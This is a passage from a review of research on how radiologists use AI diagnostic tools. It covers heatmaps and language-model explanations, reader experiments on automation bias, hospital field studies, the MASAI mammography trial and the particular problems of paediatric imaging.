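An earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues compared annotated advice with plain advice, but only when the advice was correct. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* (2023) reports that annotations on chest radiographs clearly improved the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine, while radiologists improved only slightly. Because all the advice was correct, any increase in trust would have raised accuracy.

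### Heatmaps compared with advice alone

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect doctors from a tool that relies on a shortcut. The participants were 457 hospital clinicians, not radiologists, who judged what had caused patients' breathing failure. Some of the tools were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

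Without any tool, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. An unbiased tool raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased tools lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (the figures are rounded) was well within chance. If heatmaps do protect clinicians against shortcuts, the effect was too small to restore most of the lost accuracy.

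Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, added written explanations to the comparison. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 radiographs: 20 with advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a sentence or two of text, and 20 with both. They saw the four sets in random order. Participants thought they were using four different tools, but the same network produced all the advice, which was right 70 per cent of the time.

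Accuracy across all the radiographs did not differ significantly between the four displays, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated correct from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only text were less accurate than those who saw heatmaps (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3 points). People who saw only text agreed with the tool 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent for the other displays.

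Participants liked the text explanations best, even though these most encouraged them to accept errors. They ranked heatmaps last, just below no explanation, and thought the tool with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the tool with text. Explanations also lengthened decisions, from an average of 36.0 seconds with advice alone to 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with both a heatmap and text.

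Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was, not whether it was faithful to the network. These ratings help explain why there was no overall effect. Heatmaps lowered people's accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation when a good heatmap accompanied wrong advice or a poor one accompanied correct advice. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, heatmap and text together worked better than either one alone.

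A doctor at work cannot know which situation applies. Kayser's group chose the cases so that explanations of every quality were well represented. A tool whose errors mostly came with sensible-looking maps, as in Chapagai's tests, would probably do worse.

### Heatmaps that seemed to reduce automation bias

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) obtained a much more encouraging result in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms in three rounds: without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category, which made them wrong but believable.

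AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that when radiologists saw the AI recommendation before deciding, they followed altered advice in 65 of 180 decisions without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. When they gave a reading before seeing the recommendation, they abandoned a correct reading for the altered advice in 61 of 180 decisions without heatmaps and 31 of 180 with them.

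The least experienced radiologists improved most with heatmaps. When the advice came first, they followed 25 of 60 altered recommendations (41.7 per cent) without heatmaps and 12 of 60 (20.0 per cent) with them. But this result comes from only two people, because the six radiologists were split equally into three groups by experience.

The order of the rounds is a more serious concern. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as "sequential", with at least a month between sessions, and does not say whether their order was randomized. If the heatmap round came last for everyone, the readers had already seen each mammogram twice and used the tool for a full round. Either could have made them less willing to follow it. Kayser's group avoided this by giving each participant the four displays in a random order.

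The altered advice may also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they would be for catching real errors. When a network makes a mistake, its score and heatmap tend to agree because they come from the same calculation. The researchers changed the recommendation after the network had produced it. If they left the heatmap unchanged, an attentive reader might have noticed that it didn't fit the new recommendation. For example, a reader advised to treat a breast as more suspicious might have found nothing on the heatmap to support that advice.

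The raw counts also suggest a larger effect than the statistical model does. In the counts, heatmaps cut the odds of following altered advice by about 62 per cent when the advice came first, but the adjusted estimate is 44 per cent. That would still be a large benefit, and the experiment is worth repeating with more readers, a random order and a network's own mistakes.

It is also unclear whether the readers became better at telling good advice from bad or just more sceptical. On the unaltered cases, their accuracy was 86.2 per cent without AI and 90.1 per cent with AI and heatmaps, so they did not reject the tool entirely. To show that heatmaps widened the gap between accepting correct and wrong advice, one would need their accuracy on the unaltered cases with AI but no heatmaps.

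Pesapane advises residents to treat heatmaps as a prompt to look again, because a heatmap can make an incorrect assessment "feel more convincing rather than less". He also tells them to protect themselves by forming their own reading before opening the AI output. His group's experiment gives little support for that advice. Without heatmaps, readers followed the altered recommendation about as often when they had given a reading first (33.9 per cent) as when they had not (36.1 per cent), although the two figures measure slightly different things. A written record of the first reading would still show how the tool had influenced the reader.

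### Written reasons from language models

Large language models can explain a diagnosis as a colleague might, for example by naming a finding, its location and what it implies. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists and 20 difficult cases with CT or MRI images. A control group worked without AI advice. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

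Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasons were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group's and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw little more than the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists recognize the model's errors.

Their figures on how often radiologists followed the model do not clearly support that conclusion. Radiologists accepted 30.4 per cent of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons, and between 25 and 31 per cent of those that came with little or no explanation. The reasons seem to have persuaded them more when the model was right. GPT-4 was also right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 per cent otherwise. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this difference, but showed no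 significant benefit in another that was limited to cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

The lists did much worse. Radiologists followed the top diagnosis on a list in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer's group suggests that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. The result is rather surprising because doctors often make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one answer too early.

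AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) describes a study from Seoul National University Hospital in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. Each step up in the quality of the models' written reasons lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21 per cent, but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71 per cent. In one case the model argued persuasively for the wrong tumour, and four of five readers accepted it. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

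A well-written explanation carries a risk similar to that of a good heatmap. It at least names signs that a radiologist can look for, but a radiologist in a hurry may take the fluency of the text as evidence and not look for them.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments used quite different advice, readers and comparisons:

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Share wrong | Readers | Comparison with advice alone? |
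|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated | 12 of the last 40 | 27 radiologists | No |
| Taib and colleagues | Commercial tool | 28 of 60 | 10 screening readers | No, with unaided reading |
| Johns Hopkins | Simulated | 2 of 8 | 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Simulated, some of it biased | Varied | 457 hospital clinicians | Yes |
| Kayser and colleagues | Research network | 30% | 85 doctors and students | Yes |
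| Pesapane and colleagues | Network with altered advice | 30% altered | 6 breast radiologists | Yes, apparently in a fixed order |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | 20 to 35%, depending on format | 101 radiologists | Yes, nearly |

Researchers who invent the AI advice can place an error on any image, including one that most readers would find easy. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, 97 per cent of physicians recognized the air around the right lung when the tool identified it correctly, but only about a quarter did when the tool suggested pneumonia instead. Wrong advice can therefore sway physicians strongly, but a good network would seldom miss such a case. Real errors are more likely to fall on images that are hard for everyone, where readers have less reason to overrule the tool. An experiment with invented errors may exaggerate how often a tool misleads readers on easy images and reveal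 little about hard ones.

Most of these experiments include far more wrong AI advice than a hospital would accept, because researchers need enough errors to analyse. Radiologists who see an error every third or fourth case have good reason to become suspicious, but they may stop checking if they see one only every hundredth case. Experiments with many errors could therefore understate how readily radiologists accept any single error, while overstating the total harm because harm grows with the number of errors.

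Cancer is also much more common in the test sets than in screening. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's experiment showed cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used the same proportion in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* to study how such a high share itself affects readers. Radiologists who expect half of the women to have cancer may well be more inclined to believe the AI when it flags a mammogram.

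Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in Dratsch's, Pesapane's and the Seoul experiments, but even Dratsch's most experienced group graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Kayser's participants were not specialists, so radiologists might benefit more than they did from a poor heatmap that exposes an error, or be less easily persuaded by fluent text. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

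A study can isolate the effect of an explanation only if some readings include the same advice without the explanation. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (2024), nine radiologists first read breast ultrasound images without AI advice. They then received the network's risk estimate along with matching examples and scores for how much each example contributed. Any improvement could have come from the risk estimate, the examples or a second look at the image. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) reports a benefit from showing readers more about how a tool works, but it had only four readers, and they had already classified the same 200 images twice.

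The studies that compared explained with unexplained advice offer at best modest evidence that heatmaps help. Jabbour's group found no clear protection against biased advice, and Kayser's found no overall benefit. Pesapane's group found a large benefit, but with fewer readers and a weaker design. For now, radiologists have more reason to expect a heatmap to change how readily they accept a flag than to help them notice when the flag is wrong.

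All of these experiments also took place in artificial settings. The Johns Hopkins physicians worked on a website for a ten-dollar gift card, without a queue of patients or any consequence for a missed diagnosis. They used the tool for eight cases, whereas a hospital radiologist may use one for years and learn where it fails.

### Patients who see the radiologist and the AI disagree

A radiologist who overrules a tool may have to justify the decision to the patient. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine they had undergone a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Some received a result from a radiologist alone, and some from a radiologist and an AI tool that agreed. For the rest, the two disagreed, and the radiologist recommended either more or less testing than the AI did.

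| Who recommended what | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose what the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist wanted more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist wanted less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Participants objected to disagreement between the radiologist and the AI only when the radiologist was the less worried of the two. They then rated the radiologist lower and were less willing to recommend them to family and friends. The reaction was stronger among people who generally prefer more medical treatment. People who prefer less treatment disliked a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI, but they did not clearly favour one who wanted less.

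These answers may have little to do with AI. The group that objected read that the AI had measured a 9 mm nodule with a cancer risk of 5 to 15 per cent, and that the radiologist had measured 7 mm with a risk of 1 to 2 per cent. Anyone might want another test after seeing the higher risk, whoever supplied it. A group that read about two radiologists with the same disagreement would have shown whether the AI made a difference. The participants were members of the public, and most spent less than about ten minutes on the questionnaire.

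If patients do react this way, they lose some confidence in a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false flag, but not in one who orders a scan that the tool did not recommend. Together with the fear of being sued for ignoring a correct flag, this could lead radiologists to order tests that they consider unnecessary.

EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* (2026) describes a randomized survey by Pesapane and colleagues, also with hypothetical results, in which trust fell when the AI's result conflicted with the mammography report. EMJ suggests that giving patients some context about the AI's role and limits could prevent needless anxiety and follow-up. A radiologist can do this without knowing why the network flagged the image, for example by telling the patient how often the tool's flags are false.

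## What happens in hospitals that use these tools

Radiologists in a hospital may use the same tool for years, and they largely decide for themselves how much attention to give each result. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe how 40 radiologists did this at a large US teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months starting in January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists diagnose over 1,000 cases, and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists explained much of their thinking aloud because they were often teaching residents or students.

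The study covered three departments. Chest radiologists had a tool that marks possible cancers on lung CT scans, and breast radiologists had one that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The paediatric department's tool estimates bone age, a child's skeletal maturity, from a hand radiograph. All three tools used neural networks and had good published accuracy, but their results came without explanations. In each department, radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in most cases the result differed from their opinion.

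### Probing a mark on a CT scan

Chest radiologists search hundreds of images per patient for nodules, small pale spots that may be cancer and can look just like blood vessels in cross-section. The tool drew circles around suspected nodules. It sometimes left out a nodule the radiologist had found, but more often it circled something the radiologist had not reported. The radiologists could not see why it circled one spot and not another.

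The radiologists responded by zooming in on the spot, scrolling through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued as a vessel would, changing the contrast, and looking for it on earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the patient's images rather than the network. They found their own reasons for or against a nodule but still did not know the network's.

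One radiologist, Dr. T, finished reading a scan and then found that the tool had marked three nodules he had not reported. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Dr. F quickly dismissed two marks as bits of bone protruding from the chest wall, which he said can look like nodules, so he had a good idea of what had triggered the marks. The pneumonia flag discussed earlier came without that kind of information.

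Chest radiologists regularly changed their minds after such checks, and some came to depend on the tool. When a technical fault delayed the result for one scan, Dr. V messaged the technician, telephoned, worked on another case while she waited, and finally, reluctantly, wrote the report without it. She said the tool occasionally found something real that she had looked at and dismissed.

Radiologists can check the tool this way only when it has marked something. When neither they nor the tool found a nodule, they felt reassured and moved on. In the Nottingham experiment, readers missed more cancers when the tool had not marked them. Urbanside's radiologists read the scan before seeing the tool's result, which may have partly protected them from this effect, but the study did not measure how many cancers they missed.

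### Setting the result aside

On a typical day, each breast radiologist at Urbanside assessed more than 100 patients, spending an average of less than three minutes on each. The tool marked suspected masses with a star and suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium) with a triangle. Dr. C could not see why it had marked some calcifications and not others on the same image that looked identical to her. Dr. K could not see why it had marked an area of tissue that looked just like normal tissue elsewhere in the image. They and their colleagues usually looked at a mark briefly and then ignored it.

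The radiologists also gave little weight to missing marks. They would go ahead with a biopsy of a worrying area even if the tool had not marked it. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images of an area. A week later, Dr. L opened the original mammogram and noticed that the tool had not marked that area. After studying the new images, she judged the area benign. The patient might have avoided the second visit if the first radiologist had trusted the tool, but without long-term follow-up nobody could say whether the tool was right.

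Paediatric radiologists estimate bone age by comparing the child's radiograph with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool entered its own estimate in the draft report, in years and months. The two estimates roughly matched in about a third of cases. In one case where they differed, Dr. D put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the tool estimated close to 10. To find out why, she compared the radiograph with the textbook again, saw nothing new, and kept her own estimate.

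The precision of results such as 11 years 8 months also puzzled Dr. D. She said that if someone asked how she knew, she would have to say she didn't. She and a colleague wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones, in which case they might have disagreed with it. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that heatmaps were available for the algorithm, but the hospital had not installed them. A heatmap centred on the wrist would have given Dr. D a reason to discount the result, though it would not have explained how the tool arrived at such a precise age.

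Some of these disagreements may not have affected the child's care. In published tests, the tool's classification of a child's bone age as normal or abnormal matched that of paediatric radiologists in more than 95 per cent of cases. Their estimates of the exact age could still differ often, because two estimates a year apart can both fall within the normal range.

### Why only one department probed the results

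Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether radiologists probe a result depends on how much the tool reduces their doubt, how much time they have, and what else they can examine.

| | Chest | Breast | Paediatric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main doubt before seeing the result | Whether they had found every nodule | Whether a finding was malignant | Little doubt |
| Time | Heavy workload, but they thought the tool worth the extra time | Under three minutes per patient | Seven or eight bone ages a day among 40 to 50 other examinations |
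| Further evidence | Neighbouring slices, contrast settings, earlier scans | A few views of each breast, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One radiograph and a textbook |
| Usual response | Probed the result and often revised their opinion | Looked briefly and ignored it | Looked again at the same images and kept their opinion |

The chest tool helped with its users' main worry, overlooking a nodule. The mammography tool also marked places on the image, but breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether a finding was malignant than to spot it, and a star or triangle helped little with that decision. In the paediatric department, the tool's result raised doubts about a task that had seemed straightforward, and the radiologists had nothing else to examine that might resolve those doubts.

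These explanations are plausible but hard to separate, because the departments differed in all three respects at once and each had its own tool. The mammography tool may also have marked too much. If 5 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, and a tool flags 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others, it would flag about 104 of every 1,000 women. Only 4 or 5 of those flagged would have cancer, and the radiologist would already have found most of those cancers. Spending an extra minute on each flagged woman would take more than an hour and a half and find perhaps one more cancer, so ignoring the marks could be a sensible use of limited time.

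The study has no outcome data, so it cannot show that the chest radiologists' revisions were improvements or that the other departments lost anything by ignoring their tools. It does weaken the claim that good published accuracy is enough to make doctors use a result, because two of the three departments at Urbanside rarely used results from tools with good published figures. A leader of AI research there believed such accuracy was enough and saw no need for explanations.

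Lebovitz and colleagues do not expect explanations alone to solve the problem, since radiologists also need time to read them. The tools added work in all three departments, even in simple cases. The researchers warn that managers who buy a tool to save time may press radiologists to work faster, which would encourage them to accept or ignore its results without thinking.

### One stroke tool, three habits

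Researchers found that radiologists at a German university hospital treated a tool's results very differently, although they used it for the same task. The tool scores early stroke damage on a CT scan from 0 to 10, where 10 means no visible damage, and colours the parts of the brain that it classifies as damaged. The researchers observed the department for two days in autumn 2017, when the tool had been in routine use for almost two years, and collected 14 interviews with radiologists there.

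One group of radiologists, who had low or medium confidence in their own diagnoses, used the tool more and more. They valued a second opinion, especially at four in the morning. When the tool's result differed from theirs, they reconsidered the scan and checked whether they or the tool had made a mistake. They had learned, for example, that the tool sometimes labeled an old stroke as new, and they could often rule out a new stroke from the patient's history. One said he would not write down the score without understanding it.

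More confident radiologists tended to recommend the tool to junior colleagues but did not let it affect their own decisions. They checked its results mainly to see how good it was, and quickly dismissed any that contradicted their own judgment. A third group, mostly very confident, had nearly stopped using it. They remembered its errors and were unimpressed by their department's figures on its accuracy.

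All of these radiologists could see the coloured image showing where the tool had found damage, but they still used the tool in different ways. Some coped with its opacity by learning its typical errors, which takes months, and a software update can make that knowledge outdated.

The interviews cannot show which group made better diagnoses. The tool's measured sensitivity was only about 50 per cent, and its specificity was 90 to 95 per cent. If those figures apply to whole scans, a radiologist who puts the chance of stroke damage at 20 per cent should lower it to about 12 per cent if the tool finds nothing, or raise it to between 56 and 71 per cent if the tool finds damage. The tool was therefore a rather weak safeguard against missing a stroke, although this was one of the main reasons its keenest users gave for consulting it.

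### Pulmonary embolism over five years

Hospital records cover many more radiologists than interviews and observation do, though they seldom show what the radiologists were thinking. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The scans came from eight sites of a US health system, which introduced a convolutional network for this diagnosis between August 2019 and July 2022.

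When the network detected an embolism, the software moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a preview of the key image, overlaid with a heatmap. For a negative result, it showed only a grey indicator. Radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of negative results and 84 per cent of positive ones.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. The difference may largely reflect how rare embolism is, as the shares of all scans suggest:

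| | Radiologist diagnosed embolism | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Network detected embolism | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Network did not | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. Disagreements over positive results look more frequent because the network produced so few positive results. A radiologist who ignored the network and diagnosed embolism in a random tenth of patients would still agree with 90 per cent of its negative results.

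Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the network's positive results in the first year but only about 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from later events that the positive results were usually right, or they may have begun checking them less carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that a hospital's incentives, including fear of liability for a missed embolism, could also have made radiologists more likely to agree with the network.

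The rejection rates fit either explanation. If 88 of every 100 flags were correct, radiologists who rejected 30 in the first year dismissed at least 18 real embolisms, while those who rejected 12 in the second year may have rejected only false alarms. If only 70 of every 100 were correct, the first year's rejections may all have been right, and radiologists in the second year accepted at least 18 false alarms. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which patients had an embolism, but the study's only standard was the radiologists' own reports.

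Rejections may also have fallen for reasons other than a change in radiologists' attitudes. The network flagged about 11 per cent of scans, so the fall should have added roughly two diagnoses of embolism per 100 scans if everything else had stayed the same. The study found no clear change in the overall rate of diagnosis, which was about 10 per cent, although the monthly figures varied enough to hide one. The radiologists or patients may have changed, or the network may have produced fewer false flags, although its core functions reportedly stayed the same. Yearly figures for how often it flagged scans would help explain the fall.

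Later scans do not settle whether radiologists were right to reject a flag. When patients returned within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the network agreed that the new scan showed an embolism in 31 per cent of cases and that it showed none in 65 per cent. The group was probably only about 26 patients, judging by these percentages, and some of the clots may have been new. A negative second scan does not prove the first diagnosis wrong, because treatment may have cleared the clot. Even when both had diagnosed an embolism on the first scan, they agreed on one again in only 36 per cent of repeat scans.

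The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the preview image. The quarter of radiologists who did so most often, for 45 per cent of alerts, agreed with 81 per cent of positive results. Those who did so least often, for 8 per cent of alerts, agreed just as much. Agreement peaked at 91 per cent in a group between them, who did so for 26 per cent of alerts. The study suggests that the radiologists who used the preview most examined the evidence and found reasons to reject some flags, while those who used it least relied on their own reading. If so, radiologists who check the evidence carefully and those who barely check it can reject flags equally often. But the records do not show what anyone concluded from the heatmap, and the radiologists also had the full scan to examine.

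Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. On average, women rejected 11.6 per cent and men 18.0 per cent. Years of experience made no clear difference. Part of the variation between radiologists is probably due to chance, because a quarter of them had read so few scans (a median of seven) that many would have seen one flag or none.

After the tool was introduced, the average time from order to diagnosis and patient death rates stayed roughly the same, while the average number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have left estimating the tool's causal effects to later work, so these figures do not show whether it helped patients.

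### The MASAI trial

Randomized trials can show whether patients do better, and the best evidence comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with the AI tool Transpara.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists always saw the score. The software marked suspicious regions only when the score was 8 or more, and the radiologists first read the images without the marks. Each marked region had its own score, but the software gave no reason for it.

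An early analysis of about 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the difference was significant when all the women were included. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then published the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

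| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, the interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did, but it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI.

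The gain in sensitivity came mostly from cancers found at screening. The rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82, against 93 without), while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78 per cent. Some of the 76 might have been found at the next screening anyway, or might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would test this.

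### What the trials show about the need for reasons

MASAI supports Alex London's view that a well-tested tool can help patients even if nobody can explain its results. The radiologists did not know why a mammogram scored 10, yet the screening programme found more cancers with no loss of specificity and far less work. Any automation bias was too weak to cancel the benefit. This is better evidence than the reader experiments, because the readings affected real patients.

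But the trial compared AI with no AI, so it cannot show whether explanations would have improved the results further. The marks also gave the radiologists some help in judging a flag, since they could examine the marked region much as Urbanside's chest radiologists checked a circled spot. They may have supplied their own reasons in many cases, but the trial did not record how they decided.

In the trial, radiologists also had to weigh the tool's output against their own judgement less often. Much of the saving in work came from using the score to decide how many people read a mammogram, a rule radiologists can follow without understanding the score. For the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest scores, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. This rule could lead a radiologist to recall a woman without seeing anything worrying on her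 mammogram. It probably works well on average, but radiologists must still decide which findings are obviously false alarms.

Urbanside's breast radiologists were also shown unexplained marks on mammograms, but mostly ignored them. The tools and protocols differed too much for a strict comparison, but opacity alone evidently does not determine whether a tool is useful. In MASAI, the marks appeared on only about 30 per cent of examinations, the scores indicated how much suspicion was warranted, and the sorting reduced the number of readings. These differences address doubt and time, two of the three influences that Lebovitz and colleagues identified.

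MASAI's results may not hold everywhere. All the readings took place at one Swedish unit, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Only those with more than two years could read a mammogram alone. Lång and colleagues used one version of the software, and mammography machines from one manufacturer. Less experienced radiologists might follow wrong scores more often, as they did in some of the reader experiments.

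Larger programmes have reported similar gains, although without randomization. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of AI in the German programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that this study covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. The same review reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. Other changes in the women, the radiologists or the equipment could account for part of these differences.

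Hospitals can also hide the AI result from radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI score. An examination with a high enough score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the first readings from automation bias, but the radiologists at the meeting must still decide what to do about examinations that only the AI flagged.

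Hospitals can also use the score to decide who gets a different test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women with negative mammograms but high AI risk scores. The rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an additional MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Nobody had to explain the score, because the MRI gave radiologists new images to judge. The comparison shows the value of MRI for these women, but not whether the AI score selected them better than another method would have.

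A direct test of whether explanations are needed would give every radiologist the same tool and add explanations for a random selection of patients. It would probably have to be very large, since more than 100,000 women were too few to show whether AI lowers the rate of interval cancers, and an explanation is likely to have a smaller effect than the whole tool. England began a trial in November 2026 that may be large enough. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cover nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether AI-assisted tools improve early detection, but does not mention explanations.

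## Why opacity is harder to manage in children's imaging

The MASAI trial showed that an unexplained score can help patients when researchers have tested the tool on many people like them. Researchers have tested few tools this way in children. Radiologists also have fewer ways to check a doubtful flag on a child's scan, because another scan may involve radiation or sedation and a specialist may not be available.

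### Normal anatomy that changes with age

The thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, is large in infants and shrinks as a child grows. On a baby's chest radiograph it can widen the central shadow much as a tumour would in an adult. An infant's heart can normally take up as much as 55 per cent of the chest's width, while an adult's usually counts as enlarged if it takes up more than half. Children's bones also have growth plates, bands of cartilage that close in adolescence. Until then, they show up as dark lines and can resemble fractures.

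Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested the commercial chest X-ray tool Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg. Its developers had trained it on 262,445 radiographs of adults. The tool flagged a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) in 77 children, but only 6 had a mass there. Of its 127 flags for an enlarged heart, 53 were correct. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the thymus caused some of these errors.

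If a network flags a wide shadow on a child's chest image, a heatmap would be little help, since it would mark the same place for a normal thymus as for a tumour. The shadow may really be wide, so to dismiss the flag, a radiologist has to know how wide it normally is at that child's age.

### Diseases the tool has no name for

Doctors consider some diagnoses in children that they don't consider in adults. Sammer (2022), in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, gives the example of pyloric stenosis, in which thickened muscle blocks the outlet of the stomach and can make a baby vomit. A network trained on adults has no score for such a disease, so it either misses the disease or reports it as something else.

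Two of the Freiburg cases show the second kind of error. In a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first right rib, the tool marked the correct area but labeled it consolidation, fibrosis and a nodule, with a score of 73 out of 100. In a four-year-old with a malformation of the vessels in the chest wall, it marked an abnormal area but reported consolidation and fluid around the lung. Both maps would have passed a localization test, but a radiologist who also trusted the labels might have treated the second child for pneumonia.

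Salih, Menegaz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric* that a model of an adult disease can produce a false explanation when applied to children, because the same disease may have different risk factors and signs at different ages.

Some software for children explicitly compares scans with normal anatomy. *The Expanding Frontier* (Guarnera, Napolitano and colleagues, 2025) describes MELD, which searches brain MRI for focal cortical dysplasia, a small malformation that often causes epilepsy. MELD compares features such as the thickness and folding of the cortex with those in a large database of healthy people and patients. A radiologist can at least check whether the cortex looks thick at the marked spot.

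### Small datasets

*Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that children account for less than 1 per cent of the roughly 112,000 images in the NIH collection, on which CheXNet was trained. Spread evenly over 18 years of childhood, that would be at most about 62 images per year of age. Children's share is below 2 per cent in Stanford's collection and about 3 per cent in PadChest, a large Spanish collection.

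Small numbers also make testing less informative. Only 2 of the 958 children in Freiburg had a pneumothorax. The tool found both, so its measured sensitivity was 100 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16 to 100 per cent. A radiologist who cannot see the tool's reasons would normally rely on its test results, but for pneumothorax in children these provide almost no information.

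### More ultrasound and MRI

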